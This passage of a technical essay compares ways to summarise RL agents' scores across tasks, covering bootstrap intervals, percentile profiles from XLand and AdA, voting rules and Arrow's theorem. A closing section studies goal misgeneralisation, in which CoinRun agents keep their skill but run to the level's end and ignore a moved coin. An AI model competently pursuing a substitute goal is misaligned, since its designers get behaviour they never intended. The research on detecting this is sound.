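| 0.5 | 25% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.65 | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
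| 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

If no score is negative, the area under the curve equals the mean. This area is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.675 for B and 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675 for C, but B's curve is higher at low score levels and C's is higher at high ones.

If one agent's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first agent stochastically dominates the second and has at least as high a mean, median, minimum and tail mean. None of the three agents dominates another. For example, B does not dominate A, because A has one score above 0.8 and B has none. Agarwal and colleagues report that dominance is rare on benchmarks with many tasks, where the curves often cross several times.

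Their profiles compare algorithms, so each task has results from several training runs. With M tasks, N runs per task and a score xₘₙ for run n on task m, the height of the curve at level τ is

F(τ) = (1/MN) × (the number of scores xₘₙ greater than τ)

A single outlier run can move this curve by at most 1/(MN). An older profile, which Bellemare and colleagues used for Atari, averages the runs on each game and then counts the games whose average is above each level. One outlier run can lift a game's average above a level, which moves that curve by 1/M.

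### A hundred runs per game

The choice of summary also affects how many training runs a reliable comparison needs. Agarwal and colleagues studied this on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an algorithm may take only 100,000 steps per game, or two to three hours of play. Most published results there came from three or five runs per game, and researchers usually compared algorithms by the median of their 26 average scores.

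Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game and scored each run by its average return over 100 episodes after training. They also trained a variant of DrQ and did some extra runs of DER, bringing the total to 18,200 runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time. As in the 2012 Atari study, each agent played only the game it had trained on, but the statistical problems are the same in any comparison of algorithms over several tasks and training runs.

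To imitate smaller studies, the researchers drew 100,000 random subsets of these runs and calculated each one's median. The medians varied widely, and several published medians were far from the average of the subset medians. OTR scored higher than DER in the published figures, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be the better algorithm.

The median is also biased when there are few runs, meaning that it would be wrong even if averaged over many such studies. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0 on one game, and on each of two other games scores 1 in half of its runs and 0 in the rest. Its true average scores are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per game, the measured median is 1 if the algorithm scores 1 on both of the other games, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. The expected median is therefore 0.25, half the true value.

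In the Atari data, the size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, over a third of its average lead of 0.08 over the variant of DrQ. SPR's expected interquartile mean differed by 0.006 between 3 and 100 runs.

In another experiment, the researchers compared SPR with a hypothetical algorithm whose scores had the same distribution, raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed about 25 runs per game to reliably detect a 25% improvement, and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement. When the two algorithms were identical, their medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs each. The interquartile mean needed far fewer runs, which is the main reason Agarwal and colleagues prefer it, and a good reason to use it for comparing algorithms when training is expensive. But failures on the bottom quarter of the tasks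 are just as important to the person who uses the agent.

More runs do not make a comparison fair if researchers score the algorithms differently. CURL's published result used the best of ten evaluations during training instead of the performance at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published result, so their data strongly support DER as the better of the two.

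### Intervals for new training runs

Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing an interval with every summary, calculated with a method called the stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task separately, draw N runs at random from the N available runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the summary, such as the interquartile mean, from these scores.
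3. Repeat this many times (Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Because the summary combines runs from all the tasks, the method needs fewer runs per game than an interval for a single game would. The researchers checked it by simulating small studies with samples from 200 runs of DER and counting how often the interval contained the value calculated from all 200. The intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

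They then applied these tools to published results. On 55 Atari games with much longer training, the algorithms ranked differently by median than by interquartile mean. M-IQN's reported median was better than Rainbow's, but the two algorithms' intervals overlapped heavily. On six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on.

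The same happened on Procgen, which does test generalisation to new levels. The researchers calculated the probability that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen game. UCB-DrAC had been reported as an improvement over PLR, but its probability of beating PLR was only 40 to 50%.

### Intervals for new tasks

The stratified bootstrap resamples the training runs but keeps the tasks fixed. Its interval therefore estimates how much the result would change if someone trained the algorithms again and tested them on the same tasks. Thousands of runs per game would make the interval very narrow, but they would provide no more information about how the algorithms perform on a game outside the 55 tested.

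The table of three agents is an extreme case because the agents are fixed and each entry averages enough episodes to remove chance. An interval for new training runs therefore does not apply, and one for new episodes would have almost no width. The results still depend on which four tasks the tester chose. If these tasks were a random sample from a larger population, the tester could draw four tasks from them with replacement, calculate each agent's mean, and repeat. The standard deviation of these means is about 0.15 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.20 for C. C's mean is higher than B's in 44% of all possible draws, lower in 37% and equal in 19%.

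Four tasks are too few for a reliable interval, and the 0.02 for B is small because its four scores happen to be similar. Resampling cannot produce a kind of task that is missing from the list, so it cannot show whether B would fail completely on a fifth kind.

In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues run an analysis of this kind on the 55 Atari games, resampling games as well as runs. The intervals are much wider than when only runs are resampled. Agarwal and colleagues describe the result as an estimate of performance on a larger, unknown population of tasks. It is hard to say what this population is when the games were picked by hand, so the wide intervals are probably better read as a measure of how much the result depends on which games were chosen.

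If the tasks come in families, the tester should resample whole families. Suppose there are F families with m tasks each, the families' average scores vary with variance σ²_F, and scores within a family vary with variance σ²_T. If the families are a random sample, the variance of the overall mean is

σ²_F / F + σ²_T / (Fm)

Adding tasks to each family reduces only the uncertainty that comes from differences between tasks within a family. With four families of 50 tasks each, and a standard deviation of 0.2 both between families and between tasks within a family, the standard error is about 0.10. A tester who treats the 200 tasks as independent would calculate 0.02, about a fifth of the correct value. Resampling families avoids this mistake, but some benchmarks have too few families to establish much about new kinds of task. KAGE-Bench, for example, has only six kinds of visual change.

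### XLand's reasons for using percentiles

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the most elaborate attempt to avoid both the average and the minimum. The researchers, at DeepMind, built XLand, a simulated 3D environment for up to three players. Each task consists of a world (a landscape with objects in it), a game and a set of other players. The game gives each player a goal, such as holding a yellow sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. The agent sees its own goal and earns a reward of 1 for every time step in which the goal is met. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

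Stooke and colleagues object to averaging returns for two reasons. First, although the rewards are all measured in time spent meeting the goal, the highest possible return can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Second, even with normalised scores, an average over a very large set of tasks hides failures on a small part of it. This matters more if no particular mix of tasks is the right one.

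They also rejected the minimum, because a single impossible or extremely hard task would keep it at zero and hide all progress on the rest.

They wanted an agent that fails completely on as few tasks as possible, is competent on as many as possible, and has broad ability instead of excelling at a few things. They argue that no single number can capture all of this, because two agents may each be better in a different respect.

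### XLand's test set and reference scores

To avoid missing rare kinds of task, Stooke and colleagues built a stratified test set. They classified games by how competitive they are and how evenly matched the players are, then took the same number of games from each category and, within each category, the same number at each level of goal complexity. They paired the games with worlds ranging from simple to complicated landscapes, which gave 1,678 pairs. The agent played each pair with seven sets of co-player behaviours, for a total of 11,746 tasks. One co-player does nothing, one acts at random, and the rest are agents from earlier stages of the project.

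The equal shares are a choice of weights that affects percentiles as well as means. If the designers had included twice as many difficult games, every agent's percentiles would probably be lower. The 11,746 tasks are also far from independent, since each world and game appears seven times.

The lower end of each game's scale is a return of zero. For the upper end, the researchers needed an estimate of the best possible return, which nobody knows for most games. They used what a group of trained agents could achieve:

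- performance of agent π on goal g = its average return over worlds, with the most damaging co-players and co-players' goals
- reference for goal g = the best performance of any mixture of agents in the group
- normalised score = performance / reference

The reference is the value of an equilibrium between the player with goal g and its opponents. Unlike the equilibrium in Nash averaging, this one sets only the scale within each game, not how much the game counts.

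During training, the researchers added new agents to the group after each stage. This could raise the reference scores on a separate set of validation tasks, and so lower the score of an agent that hadn't changed. For the final test, they kept the co-players and reference scores fixed, so scores from different stages are comparable. An agent can score above 1 on this test if it does better than the older agents that set the reference.

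### Percentiles from 0 to 50

Stooke and colleagues describe each agent by 51 numbers, its normalised scores at every whole percentile from 0 to 50. The 0th percentile is its worst score and the 50th is its median. The percentile at which the score first rises above zero shows what they call participation, the share of tasks on which the agent earns any reward. They count one agent as better than another only if it scores at least as high at all 51 percentiles and higher at one or more.

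By this standard, B is better than A, because A's score is 0.2 at every percentile from 0 to 50 and B's is always at least 0.6. If the comparison included the 100th percentile, neither agent would dominate, because A's best score, 0.9, is higher than any of B's. Stooke and colleagues stopped at the 50th percentile so that an agent that excels at less than half of the tasks and gets nothing on the others would rank below one with broader ability.

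B and C cannot be ranked because, with interpolation between the four scores, B is ahead up to the 33rd percentile and C is ahead from the 34th. A and C cannot be ranked either, since A has the better minimum and C has the better median.

Sorting the scores discards which task each one belongs to. B has better percentiles than A even though A beats B on Task 1. A buyer who needs an agent only for tasks like Task 1 should ignore the percentiles and choose A.

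Dominance is hard to use for making decisions because it often leaves agents unranked. Stooke and colleagues trained several agents at once and regularly replaced weaker ones with altered copies of stronger ones. In the first two of five generations, they compared agents by average participation. In the other three, they required dominance only at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. This comparison can miss failures on up to about a tenth of the tasks. In the small table, C's scores at these percentiles are 0.21, 0.42 and 0.85, so it would dominate A, even though C fails completely at Task 4 and A fails completely at none. The researchers also needed a single number to choose the best agent at the end of each later generation, and used the 10th percentile.

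### How the XLand agents did

The three main results on the test set were:

| | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two generations | 91% | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| After five generations | 95% | 0.82 | 1.12 |

Participation rose by only four points because it was already high, but the 10th percentile more than tripled. The early agents had trained with a special reward for repeatedly achieving and undoing a goal, which taught them to earn some reward on most tasks, but not much. The later agents trained on the ordinary reward. Most of the improvement would not have shown up in the participation score alone, since one rewarded step out of 900 counts as participating.

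The final agent's minimum is still zero because it never earned any reward on about 5% of the tasks. Stooke and colleagues concluded that even a person could not solve these tasks. Nearly all of them required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a certain floor, and in one a rare software error had put an object out of reach. With these tasks removed, participation was 100%.

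That figure calls for some caution because the researchers looked for impossible tasks among those the agent had failed. How hard it is to make another player move somewhere also depends on that player. In one handwritten task, the co-player follows the agent, so the agent could lead it to the right floor. The agent failed at this without practice, but after about 30 minutes of further training it succeeded consistently on an easy version.

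The agent also failed some of the 42 handwritten tasks, which the participation figure for the generated test set does not cover. Many of these were tasks that the training generator would rarely or never produce. In some, the agent had to build a ramp across a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. The training worlds had no such traps. The agent also failed to build several ramps in a row, although it built a single ramp in another task.

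For this set, Stooke and colleagues did report an average return of 585. Since no agent can earn more than 900, this is at least 65% of the best possible average. The average has a clear meaning here, but it still doesn't show that some tasks had a return of zero.

### One percentile for a thousand tasks

Two years later, another DeepMind team used a simpler summary for AdA, an agent that learns during the test. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand with rules that make objects disappear or turn into others. Some rules are hidden, so the agent may have to discover them by experiment. It can attempt the same task up to 13 times in a row and remembers its earlier attempts, but its network parameters stay fixed. The researchers score only the last attempt. A single attempt measures zero-shot performance, and the improvement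 with more attempts shows how well the agent adapts.

The main test set has 1,000 held-out tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. None of their games or landscapes occur in training. The upper reference for each task is the highest last-attempt reward of a version of AdA that had extra training on the test tasks.

Bauer and colleagues usually summarise the 1,000 scores by their 20th percentile. If it is 0.5, the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of the tasks. The scores on the other 200 tasks could all be zero without changing the percentile. They chose this measure to reflect how many tasks an agent can handle, instead of rewarding exceptional scores on a few. They report that their results hold for a range of percentiles. On the small table, B has the highest 20th percentile, followed by C and then A.

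The median is often reported alongside the 20th percentile. Larger networks and longer memories improved both figures, but improved the 20th percentile more. The extra capacity seems to have helped most on tasks that were hard for the smaller agents. Reporting only medians would have hidden part of this effect.

The comparison with people used the median over 30 handwritten tasks. Both AdA and the human players improved with more attempts, and AdA improved at least as fast. But people could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, such as one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in training. The median over the 30 tasks would be the same if AdA's score on that task were much better or much worse.

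The team also needed a single ranking of agents to choose the settings for its best agent. They wanted one agent to rank above another only if it was at least as good for every number of attempts, and used Nash averaging to give each agent a score. But Nash averaging can rank one agent above another even when each is better for some number of attempts, although the team claims that such agents tie. For example, if one agent scores 0.5 with one attempt and 0.9 with thirteen, and another scores 0.4 and 1, Nash averaging puts all the weight on the single-attempt scores, so the first agent ranks higher.

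### Evaluations in 2026

Recent evaluations summarise their results in different ways. KAGE-Bench uses mean success rates, while *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* reports medians over its training runs. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports means with stratified bootstrap intervals, separately for different kinds of test task.

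In one study, researchers gave a pretrained robot policy further training in simulation on up to 144 tasks, each of which involved picking up a household object. They reported separate success rates for the training tasks, for familiar objects in new surroundings, and for six new objects in eight settings each. The methods that learn to estimate an action's value raised success by up to 58 percentage points in new surroundings and up to 39 points on new objects. A single average over all the tests would have hidden this difference.

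A mean is easier to defend for success rates than for Atari scores. However, the intervals are based on three training runs, which Agarwal and colleagues found too few for reliable intervals of this kind. The intervals also treat the six new objects as fixed, so they do not show how the results might change with six others.

Korniak and colleagues also publish the results for each new object, which show why the choice of summary statistic matters. With 144 training tasks, a method called OGPO, which trains the policy to prefer actions with high estimates, succeeded 58% of the time with atomisers but only 12% with wine bottles. Before this extra training, the policy had done much better with wine bottles. Another method, which left the policy unchanged and used the estimates only to choose among its suggested actions, succeeded 42% of the time with atomisers and 44% with wine bottles.

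## Ranking agents by votes instead of adding scores

Means, percentiles and minima all compare scores across tasks, which only makes sense if the scores are on the same scale. Lanctot and colleagues avoid this comparison by treating each task as a voter. Each task's ballot ranks the agents by their returns on that task, and a voting rule combines the ballots into one ranking. Returns don't need to be normalised, because rescaling a task's rewards doesn't change its ballot.

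### Four tasks as four voters

The returns of agents A, B and C produce these ballots:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | C | B |
| Task 2 | C | B | A |
| Task 3 | C | B | A |
| Task 4 | B | A | C |

B beats A on three tasks out of four, C beats B on three out of four, and A and C beat each other on two each. An agent is a strong Condorcet winner if it wins more tasks than it loses against every rival, and a weak one if it at least ties with every rival. C is a weak Condorcet winner here.

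The Borda rule gives an agent one point for every rival it beats on a ballot, so with three agents first place earns two points and second place one. C gets 5 points, B 4 and A 3. Copeland's rule uses only the overall result between each pair of agents and gives one point for a win and half a point for a tie. C gets 1.5, B 1 and A 0.5.

Maximal lotteries give each agent a probability instead of points. Let M(x, y) be the number of tasks on which x beats y minus the number on which y beats x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every agent y,

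Σₓ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0

An agent drawn from p then wins, in expectation, at least as many tasks as it loses against any fixed rival. As in Nash averaging, the solution is an equilibrium of a two-player game, but here both players pick agents, and the size of a score has no effect.

In the small table, B must have probability zero, because it loses to C and neither A nor C can make up for that loss. A loses to B and C beats B, so C needs at least as much probability as A. Because A and C tie, any mixture of the two that gives C at least half the probability is maximal.

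Lanctot and colleagues turn the lottery into a ranking by putting every agent with a positive probability on the top level, then repeating the procedure with the rest to fill the levels below. If the software happens to return C alone, the ranking is C, B, A. If it returns an even mixture of A and C, both go on the top level and B comes last, even though B beats A on three of the four tasks.

### Three kinds of consistency

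Lanctot and colleagues compare voting rules by three properties:

- Condorcet consistency: if there is a Condorcet winner, the rule puts it first.
- Population consistency: if the same agent wins on two separate sets of tasks, it also wins on the combined set.
- Clone consistency: adding or removing near-copies of an agent does not change whether that group of copies wins, or which other agent does.

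| Rule | Condorcet | Population | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | No | Yes | No |
| Copeland | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ranked pairs accepts the pairwise victories one at a time, from the largest margin to the smallest, and skips any that would create a cycle.

Borda can fail to single out a Condorcet winner because it gives extra points for a lopsided victory over a weak rival. In an example by Lanctot and colleagues, one athlete beats each of two rivals in three events out of five. One of those rivals beats the other in four events, so it ties with the Condorcet winner at 6 points. No rule that always names a definite winner can satisfy both Condorcet and population consistency, but maximal lotteries can because they may return probabilities instead.

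Clones matter because developers often enter several versions of one agent. Suppose someone adds weaker copies of A to the small table, each ranking just behind A on every task.

| Agents entered | Borda points (A, B, C) | Copeland points (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3, 4, 5 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| With one copy of A | 7, 7, 7 | 1.5, 2, 2 |
| With two copies of A | 11, 10, 9 | 2.5, 3, 2.5 |

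Two copies are enough to reverse the Borda ranking, though every task still puts A, B and C in the same order as before. Copeland's rule now ranks B first, while the set of maximal lotteries does not change.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some trouble of this kind is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out his conditions for people who rank policies or candidates. Applied to tasks and agents, the theorem concerns a fixed, finite list of at least two tasks and a fixed set of at least three agents. No rule for turning the tasks' rankings into an overall result satisfies all of the following:

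1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings, including rankings with ties.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if every task places agent x strictly above agent y, so does the result.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of x and y in the result depends only on how each task orders x and y.
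5. Non-dictatorship: there is no single task whose strict preferences the result always follows.

Deciding every pair by majority breaks the second condition. If three tasks rank the agents A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three tasks. Borda never produces a cycle, but it breaks the fourth condition. With two copies placed just behind A, A gets 11 points and C gets 9. If those two agents finish last on every task instead, A still gets 11 but C gets 13. Testing on a single favourite game satisfies every condition except the fifth.

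The theorem doesn't apply to maximal lotteries because a lottery is not a ranking. The repeated version does produce a ranking, so it must break one of the theorem's conditions. In the small table, it breaks the condition that including C should not change the order of A and B. B finishes above A when C is left out, but A can finish above B once C is included.

### What each summary has to compare

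Arrow's rules use only rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that the economist Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings alone carry too little information for satisfactory choices. Sen also showed that replacing rankings with scores doesn't remove the impossibility if the scores have no common scale. For tasks, having no common scale means that a tester may multiply any one task's scores by a positive number, or add a constant to them, without changing the overall ranking.

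If two agents have the same ranking on each task in two tables of scores, then for each task, multiplying by some positive number and adding some constant converts the pair's scores in the first table into their scores in the second. This rescaling must not change the result, and by independence other agents' scores are irrelevant to the pair, so the rule must rank the pair the same way for both tables. The rule therefore uses only each task's ranking of the two agents, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

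A mean of normalised scores ignores each task's scale and still produces a ranking, but only by violating independence, because the order of B and C also depends on the reference scores.

All the other summaries avoid the impossibility by assuming that something about the scores is comparable. The last column of the table lists changes that leave each summary's ranking of agents the same.

| Summary | What it needs | Harmless changes to the scores |
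|---|---|---|
| Sum or mean | Equal differences mean the same on every task | One multiplier for all tasks, and a separate constant for each |
| Minimum | Equal levels mean the same on every task | One increasing function for all tasks |
| Interquartile mean | Both levels and differences are comparable | One multiplier and one constant for all tasks |
| Product or geometric mean | A meaningful zero on each task, with no scores below it | A separate multiplier for each task |
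| Votes | Only the order within each task | A separate increasing function for each task |

Squaring all the normalised scores shows the difference between the first two rows. The means become 0.62 for C and 0.46 for B, so C wins. If the tester takes square roots instead, B wins by 0.82 to 0.71. B has the highest minimum in both cases, followed by A and then C, and the ballots do not change. A tester who cannot say whether 0.8 is twice or four times as good as 0.4 therefore has no basis for using means to break the tie between B and C, but can still compare minima if equal scores show equal competence.

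The encyclopedia's entry on Arrow's theorem, revised in December 2025, describes grading as another way to avoid the theorem's impossibility result. A tester could grade every result as failed, adequate or good, then compare the agents' median grades. Grades don't need a common unit, but "adequate" has to mean the same in a driving test as in a maze.

### Eight algorithms and 54 games

Lanctot and colleagues applied nine voting rules to the eight algorithms and 54 Atari games on which they had tested Nash averaging. Rainbow came first under every rule and was a strong Condorcet winner. They found the same rankings under all nine rules when they used a second set of results, in which the episodes started differently.

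The choice of rule mattered most for A3C, the only algorithm outside the DQN family, whose members learn to estimate the value of each action. Under plurality, which counts first places, A3C came second with the best score on 12 games, behind Rainbow with 19. It came fifth under Borda because it did worse on many of the other games. Lanctot and colleagues report that only A3C changed its relative position between rules, but two other pairs of algorithms also swap places in their detailed results for the single transferable vote, which eliminates weak candidates and passes on their ballots.

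When the researchers added a human and random play, the human's position depended almost entirely on the rule:

| Rule | Position of the human among ten |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 1st |
| Approval (counting places in the top three) | 3rd |
| Borda | 6th |
| Copeland | 7th |

The human had the best score on 19 of the 54 games but lost to six of the algorithms in pairwise comparisons across all of them. First-place finishes show where people still have an advantage, but Borda or Copeland is better for choosing an all-round player.

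The new entries also changed the order of the original algorithms. Prioritized DDQN had 6 first places and Dueling DDQN had 5. The human took three of Prioritized DDQN's first places and none of Dueling DDQN's, so Dueling DDQN moved ahead under plurality although neither algorithm's scores had changed.

Maximal lotteries had a different problem. A3C and Dueling DDQN tie in their direct comparison, and both beat every algorithm below them. Once the stronger algorithms are removed, any division of the probability between the two is therefore a solution. The software gave A3C a probability of 0.98 in the first analysis and 0.17 in the second, which reversed their order. Reporting a tie would be better.

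### A hundred and fifty adaptive agents

In an appendix, Lanctot and colleagues use the internal leaderboard for AdA, the XLand agent that learns during a test. The leaderboard lists scores for 150 agents on 46 tasks after 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 attempts at a task, with each score averaged over 250 repetitions. The researchers held a separate election for each number of attempts.

There was no Condorcet winner with one attempt, but Agent 20, a large version trained for a long time, was a strong Condorcet winner with 2, 3, 5 and 8 attempts. Some of the best agents on the first attempt were among the worst after many. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the adaptive agents may spend their early attempts exploring. A single ranking over all the attempts would have mixed zero-shot skill with the ability to learn from practice.

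After 13 attempts, agent 119, which has a longer effective memory, beats 148 of its 149 rivals in pairwise comparisons and ties with the other. Yet it comes only seventh under Borda, with points equivalent to beating about 115 rivals on an average task, compared with 120 for first-placed agent 12. Agent 119 is probably the better choice for someone choosing between two agents. The Borda result is more relevant to someone who wants a high rank on the average task, though that rank depends on the 150 agents the team happened to train.

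### The size of a victory

C leads the small table under Borda, Copeland and plurality, although it finds no hidden objects on Task 4. It would still beat B by three tasks to one with worse returns of 601, 0.71, −29 and 0, even though it would be barely better than B on those three tasks and useless on the fourth. Its mean normalised score would then be about 0.51, against B's 0.675.

Differences this small may also be due to chance, but a ballot gives them the same weight as large ones. A tester can reduce this problem by recording a tie when the difference is within the margin of error.

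Unweighted votes ignore how much each voter has at stake. *Social Choice Theory* describes a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that, in a choice between two options, total benefit is maximised when each voter's weight is proportional to their stake. If the stakes are differences in normalised scores, B and C tie again, as they do on the mean. Weighting votes by the size of each victory is therefore equivalent to adding scores, and brings back the problems of finding a common unit.

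Defenders of voting can answer that most benchmarks have no such unit. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* uses a version of the rescaling argument to justify ignoring the size of a lead. Lanctot and colleagues admit that scores may contain useful information that their method ignores. Weighting the tasks can make up for some of this loss. If Task 4 counted four times, B would beat C by four votes to three.

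The usual reasons for ignoring the strength of preferences are that citizens may deserve an equal say and that they can exaggerate how strongly they feel. These reasons apply less well to tasks such as a driving test, because a task has no right to an equal say and the tester measures its scores directly. Sen argued that a planner who ranks policies by people's welfare may use more information than how each person ranks the policies, and a tester who wants to know how useful an agent will be is in a similar position.

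A better argument for voting treats each task as evidence of which agent is better. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to voters who each have the same chance, above one half, of picking the better of two options, and whose errors are independent. A majority of them is more likely to be right than any one voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If the better agent wins each task with probability 0.6, it wins a majority of 5 tasks 68% of the time, and a majority of 55 tasks more than 90% of the time. But near-copies of a task produce the same errors, so those errors aren't independent, and when two agents have different strengths, there may be no better agent overall.

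There is some evidence that votes can predict new results. Lanctot and colleagues ranked human players of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, using about 28,000 recorded games, then checked the rankings against 3,000 other games. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the data. Copeland made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo, the rating system used in chess, but Borda did significantly worse than Elo. These were new games between people from the same population, so the result doesn't show that votes would predict an agent's performance on a new kind of task.

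### Ranks that do not depend on the other entrants

An agent's Borda points would not depend on which other agents took part if every possible policy were included. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) develops a method of this kind for people who share an environment but have different reward functions. This setting is mathematically the same as a task family in which only the reward varies.

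This version of Borda scores a policy under each reward function by the share of all possible policies it beats. Adding an agent to the test cannot change this share. To measure shares among infinitely many policies, Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and compare volumes in the space of these frequencies. Another way of describing policies could give different shares. The calculation is also hard, even with a complete mathematical model of the environment, which testers rarely have for a video game.

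Alamdari and colleagues also adapt a rule that protects minorities by letting a given percentage of voters veto the same percentage of options. With four tasks, Task 4 alone could exclude the quarter of agents that do worst on it. With more agents, this might remove one like C before the other three tasks outvote Task 4.

### Elections with infinitely many environments

Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* exploits this by treating infinitely many environments as voters. Each environment votes on whether the first of two agents is more intelligent than the second, less intelligent or equally intelligent, based on the total reward each agent collects there. As in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the agents may learn from their rewards.

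Counting votes no longer works. If one agent wins in every even-numbered environment and the other in every odd-numbered one, both have infinitely many votes. The election needs a rule that settles which sets of environments count as majorities, and an ultrafilter is such a rule. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce it through four conditions:

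1. The empty set is not a majority.
2. A majority remains a majority when more environments join it.
3. For any set of environments, either the set or its complement is a majority.
4. The environments that two majorities have in common are also a majority.

The fourth condition does not hold in ordinary elections, but it guarantees a consistent ranking. In the small table, B beats A on Tasks 2, 3 and 4, and C beats B on Tasks 1, 2 and 3. If both sets count as majorities, a consistent ranking must also place C above A. C is certain to beat A only on Tasks 2 and 3, which belong to both sets, so those two tasks must also count as a majority.

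With finitely many tasks, this condition leads back to dictatorship. Overlapping majorities can produce smaller and smaller majorities until a single task remains and decides every comparison. With infinitely many tasks, this need not happen, because there are free ultrafilters, in which no single task is a majority. Comparing agents with a free ultrafilter gives a full ranking without a dictator, and adding another agent never changes the order of the existing ones.

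The drawback is that nobody can carry out the comparison. A free ultrafilter must contain either the set of even-numbered environments or the set of odd-numbered ones, and likewise one side of every other two-way division of the list, with all these selections consistent. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but also that it is impossible to give an explicit example. Different free ultrafilters can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* says that its method is no use for concrete calculations, and offers it as a way to prove general facts about comparisons of intelligence.

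An agent that behaves like agent X if its first observation is an even number, and like agent Y if it is odd, always ranks level with either X or Y. If X is brilliant and Y is hopeless, the combined agent counts as either brilliant or hopeless, depending on the ultrafilter, although most people would place it somewhere in between.

Under a free ultrafilter, the results in any finite set of environments also have no effect on the ranking. If single environments are never majorities, the third and fourth conditions imply that no finite set is a majority either. An agent could fail in the first billion environments without losing its place in the ranking, so no test on finitely many environments can settle which of two agents ranks higher.

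## Agents that keep their skill but pursue the wrong goal

Every scoring rule so far uses returns, which measure how much reward an agent collected but not what it did. In Task 4, agent C finds none of the ten hidden objects and gets a return of 0. Suppose the objects were in red boxes throughout C's training but are in blue boxes in Task 4. C might get stuck in a corner, or it might open every red box by the shortest route and find them all empty. Both episodes would have a return of 0, so no normalising, weighting or voting could distinguish them.

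Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skill but pursues a goal that no longer earns reward. For example, the agent may efficiently open the wrong boxes, whereas an agent that gets stuck has lost its skill.

An agent that loses its skill needs a different repair from one that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the environment responds and one of the reward. Improving the environment model would probably make the agent more competent. But if the reward model is biased, this could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

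### Full marks for a substitute goal

An agent can also earn the full return while pursuing the wrong goal. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that seeks the coin and one that heads right will both collect it. The 97.8% success rate that Cobbe and colleagues measured on new levels is therefore compatible with either goal. Testing on more levels of the same kind would make that figure more precise but would not show which goal the agent pursues.

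Two policies that earn the same return on every test task will get the same score on any measure computed from those returns. Out-of-distribution tasks do not necessarily distinguish them. Longer levels, new backgrounds and faster monsters may be new to the agent, but if the coin is still at the end of the level, an agent that heads right can still reach it. A test can separate two goals only if it includes a task where they require different behaviour.

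*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation, because the reward does not favour the intended goal over the others.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure in deep reinforcement learning. They trained PPO agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them on levels with the coin at a random accessible point. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

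An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so the success rate needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. It did not seek the coin and kept moving right past it. Without the baseline, 59% might look like the result of a clumsy agent that seeks the coin.

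In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and also tested the agents with an invisible coin. The agents earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that they had been hitting the visible coin by accident too. In the researchers' *coinrun videos*, the agent dodges monsters, passes the coin and waits at the end until time runs out, earning zero reward.

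Varying the coin's position during training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

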